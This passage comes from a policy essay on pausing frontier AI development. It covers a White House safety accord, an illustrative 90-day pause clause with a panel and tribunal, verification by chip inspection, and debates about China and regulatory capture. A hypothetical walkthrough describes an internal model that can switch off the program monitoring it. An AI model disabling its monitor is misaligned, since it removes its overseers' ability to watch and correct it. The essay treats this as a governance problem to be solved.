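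The first of the accord's four points asks companies to monitor their models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and to ensure that the models do not hack into other systems. As Tom's Hardware and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (2026), describe them, the four points contain none of the main terms of a moratorium:

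| Term | Nearest equivalent in the accord |
|---|---|
| Pause | None |
| Threshold | Monitoring of capabilities, with no level that requires a response |
| Exception | None, since the accord forbids no activity that would need one |
| Review date | None, though Basu notes a vague reference to future "laws or regulations" |
| Complaint route | None, though a board committee reviews each company's progress reports |

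Trump signed the document, so the government is involved, as it is in the British insurers' Code. But the insurers faced the threat of a law, whereas Duball notes that Trump still opposes federal legislation.

Amodei and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, both called the accord "a start". The accord's outside evaluators could eventually help verify a pause, but the companies would first have to agree on one.

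### An illustrative 90-day clause

The clause below is an illustration, and no company has proposed it. It assumes that Congress has authorised the agreement, because competition law would otherwise make it too risky to sign. The government appoints a panel of five people with no financial interest in the companies, one of whom is always on call.

| Term | Illustrative rule |
|---|---|
| Parties | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, including their affiliates. Other developers may join |
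| Trigger | The panel confirms that AI has doubled the overall rate of progress at any signatory. It has 14 days to decide after a company or an embedded evaluator reports this |
| What must stop | Training more capable models, and using AI agents for research to improve capabilities. Other capabilities experiments may use only 10% of their previous computing power |
| What may continue | Sales and support of existing models |
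| Safety exception | Work to make existing models safer or easier to monitor. The panel must approve it in advance and has seven days to decide |
| Urgent security exception | Repair of a weakness that someone could exploit immediately. The company may start at once but must notify the panel within 24 hours. The panel rules within 72 hours of the notice |
| End | Day 90. The panel may extend the pause once, by 30 days, if it publishes its reasons. Computing power for research then returns to normal in steps over 60 days |
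| Complaints | A separate tribunal hears complaints from anyone, including staff and rivals, and rules within 14 days |

The clause stops research as well as training because Lifland estimates that delaying training alone gains only a few days. He prefers capping the computing power that companies use for AI research over judging whether each model is safe enough. The 10% limit is a simple version of such a cap.

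Anthropic's declaration in November shows why the trigger needs an independent panel. If one company's word had been enough, all five would have had to stop from 10 November 2026 until 8 February 2027. Google had reported only a month earlier that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress. It would have had to stop because of what Anthropic expected from future models, based on evidence Anthropic kept mostly private. Under this clause the panel would see that evidence, but Google might still not accept the panel's decision.

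### One disputed exception, day by day

Suppose the pause has begun and one signatory, Company C, finds a fault in a model it uses internally.

- **Day 20.** Engineers discover that the model can switch off the program that monitors it. The company treats this as an urgent security problem and begins ten days of retraining to make the model leave the monitor alone.
- **Day 21.** It notifies the panel, within the 24-hour limit.
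- **Day 24.** The panel lets the company repair the monitoring program but rules that the retraining is not urgent, because the company can keep the model switched off for now. The retraining stops after four days.
- **Day 25.** The company applies to finish the retraining under the safety exception.
- **Day 32.** The panel approves, on condition that the model's score on a set of research tasks rises by no more than three percentage points.
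- **Days 33 to 38.** The company completes the remaining six days of retraining.
- **Day 40.** Embedded evaluators report that the model now leaves the monitor alone. They also find that it completes 46% of the research tasks, up from 40%.
- **Day 41.** A rival complains that Company C has used a safety exception to build a better research model.
- **Day 55.** The tribunal orders Company C to lock the new version away until the pause ends.

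The procedure has failed even though everyone met their deadlines. Company C trained for four days before anyone ruled on its request. If it made a similar request every week for 12 weeks, it could train for 48 of the 90 days. A better clause would limit urgent repairs to changes to ordinary software and restrictions on access, so that retraining always needed advance approval.

The tribunal also relied on a measurement that was too imprecise to support its decision. If each version of the model attempted 200 tasks, chance alone could easily produce a difference of six points. The evaluators would need about 2,000 tasks to measure a three-point change reliably, and research tasks can take hours each. The panel would have to choose and pay for a large enough test before a pause began.

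The ruling may even have made the public less safe. Until day 90, Company C can use only the version that would switch off its monitor, though the repaired monitor may be harder to defeat. On day 91 the company can use the better research model, so it still gains an advantage from the disputed work. The tribunal could have let the company use the new version for everything except capabilities research, and kept that restriction for another 60 days. Evaluators would then have to watch how the company used it.

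### Whether anyone could verify a pause

A large training run would be easier for inspectors to detect than ordinary research. To finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, a company would need about 12,900 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second without a break. The chips would use a lot of electricity, and many employees would probably know about them.

A very large company could still hide the chips used for a secret run among its other machines. If it had a million such chips, the run would occupy only 1.3% of them. But if inspectors checked 300 of the million at random and could tell what each was doing, they would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one chip from the run.

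The difficult part is telling what a chip is doing. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training, and that developers keep detailed accounts of their training runs. Inspectors would then check that the records from a sample of chips matched those accounts. They would also need to know who owned the chips, or a company could use an undeclared data centre.

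Such checks work less well for some newer training methods. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers, which can look like serving customers. Small experiments are even harder to detect, and nobody can stop researchers from thinking of new ideas. A halt to large training runs, the part of a pause that outsiders can verify most easily, therefore seems to gain the least time.

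Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, because they can see what staff are working on as well as how the chips are being used. A company that cheated would also risk being reported by employees, more than a thousand of whom signed the July statement. Together these methods could probably expose a large and lasting breach, but they would be much less reliable against a small team that was careful for 90 days.

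### Whether developers abroad would catch up

Amodei accepts that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If they slow down more than that, he writes, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. David Sacks and other critics argue that a slowdown would simply let adversaries catch up.

The objection is weak against one 90-day pause but much stronger against several. If American developers are seven months ahead of Chinese developers, one pause would reduce the lead to about four months, a second would reduce it to about one, and a third would eliminate it. A clause that can be triggered repeatedly therefore needs either a limit on how often it applies or an agreement with China.

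Amodei has suggested several levels of international agreement. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release, possibly through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

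The prospects for such a deal are uncertain. Amodei praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report AI incidents. But within days of the two presidents' summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety despite Xi summit progress* (2026).

Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. He thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that the United States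 has other ways to hold China back, and supports three bills in Congress that would do so, including one on chip security.

Much of this disagreement is about how long the safety work will take. An American pause could be enough if the work takes three months, but if it takes ten years, even a perfectly enforced one would fail unless China joined.

### Whether progress would return in a rush

Companies could keep buying chips and collecting ideas during a pause, then use them all at once when it ended. In Anthropic's example of normal progress, a developer's computing power triples each year. At that rate it would grow by about 31% in 90 days, so companies would resume with a noticeable but limited advantage. After a two-year pause, they would have nine times their original computing power.

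The illustrative clause returns computing power for research in steps to limit how quickly developers catch up after a pause. Researchers would still have the ideas they saved up during the pause, so they would recover some of the lost progress quickly, and a 90-day pause would delay dangerous abilities by less than 90 days.

This objection matters less if companies use the time well. Amodei describes current models as a rich source of evidence about how AI can go wrong, and researchers could study them throughout a pause. The objection is much stronger if safety work depends on having the next model, because a pause would then mostly postpone the problem, although governments would still gain some time to prepare.

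### Whether large companies would entrench themselves

On the night of the September endorsements, Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their call was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that protect them from competition. Both companies have since voluntarily accepted some delays, which partly meets his challenge.

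A pause could still protect the leading developers, who would keep selling their existing models while their closest competitors could not release better ones. If the clause also applied to every small developer, those with the least money would find it hardest to pay for dealing with panels and evaluators.

The illustration avoids the second problem because small companies can stay out. They could use the 90 days to catch up, which would help competition but leave a safety gap if one of them reached the same threshold. Congress could extend the clause to any developer whose model came close to the threshold, and pay the evaluators from public funds.

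Amodei's position on state laws and lawsuits also counts against the charge of regulatory capture. He wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. A company that mainly wanted shelter would probably ask Congress to block stricter state rules and limit lawsuits. He would still benefit if a law slowed his rivals, so Congress should judge the proposal by its terms rather than by his motives.

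### A law, a ban or no slowdown at all

Without a law, a signatory could leave whenever staying became too expensive, and the others would probably follow to avoid falling behind. The panel in the illustration could not compel a company to show its records or obey a ruling. A voluntary pause might still be worth trying for a few weeks as a rehearsal, to test whether evaluators could detect forbidden work, but it would be a poor way to stop a company that expected to win the market by continuing.

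Some critics think even a compulsory 90-day pause would be far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver has to stop because slowing down does not remove the danger. He imagines that six more generations of Anthropic's models might separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of ability. A 14-day wait for each generation would total only 84 days.

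*Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026) reports that Senator Sanders's bill would pause advanced development and outlaw both superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. The main objection, reflected in the article's title, is that broad definitions could make existing products illegal. Outside Congress, a campaign called Team Human demands an international agreement to slow AI down, according to the AI safety newsletter *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

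A ban would avoid the question of when to end a voluntary pause, and companies could not opt out of the ban. But it would give up benefits that Amodei considers enormous, such as cures for major diseases, and it would last only if other countries cooperated. Häggström's analogy is persuasive if nobody can see the edge until it is too late, but if researchers can learn where it is by studying existing models, slowing down gives them time to do so.

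Other critics see no need for any slowdown. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the White House that innovation and safety do not conflict. They often don't, since customers dislike unreliable products, but customers have no way to reward a company for avoiding a catastrophe. Anthropic and OpenAI have both acknowledged that delaying their models for safety puts them at a competitive disadvantage.
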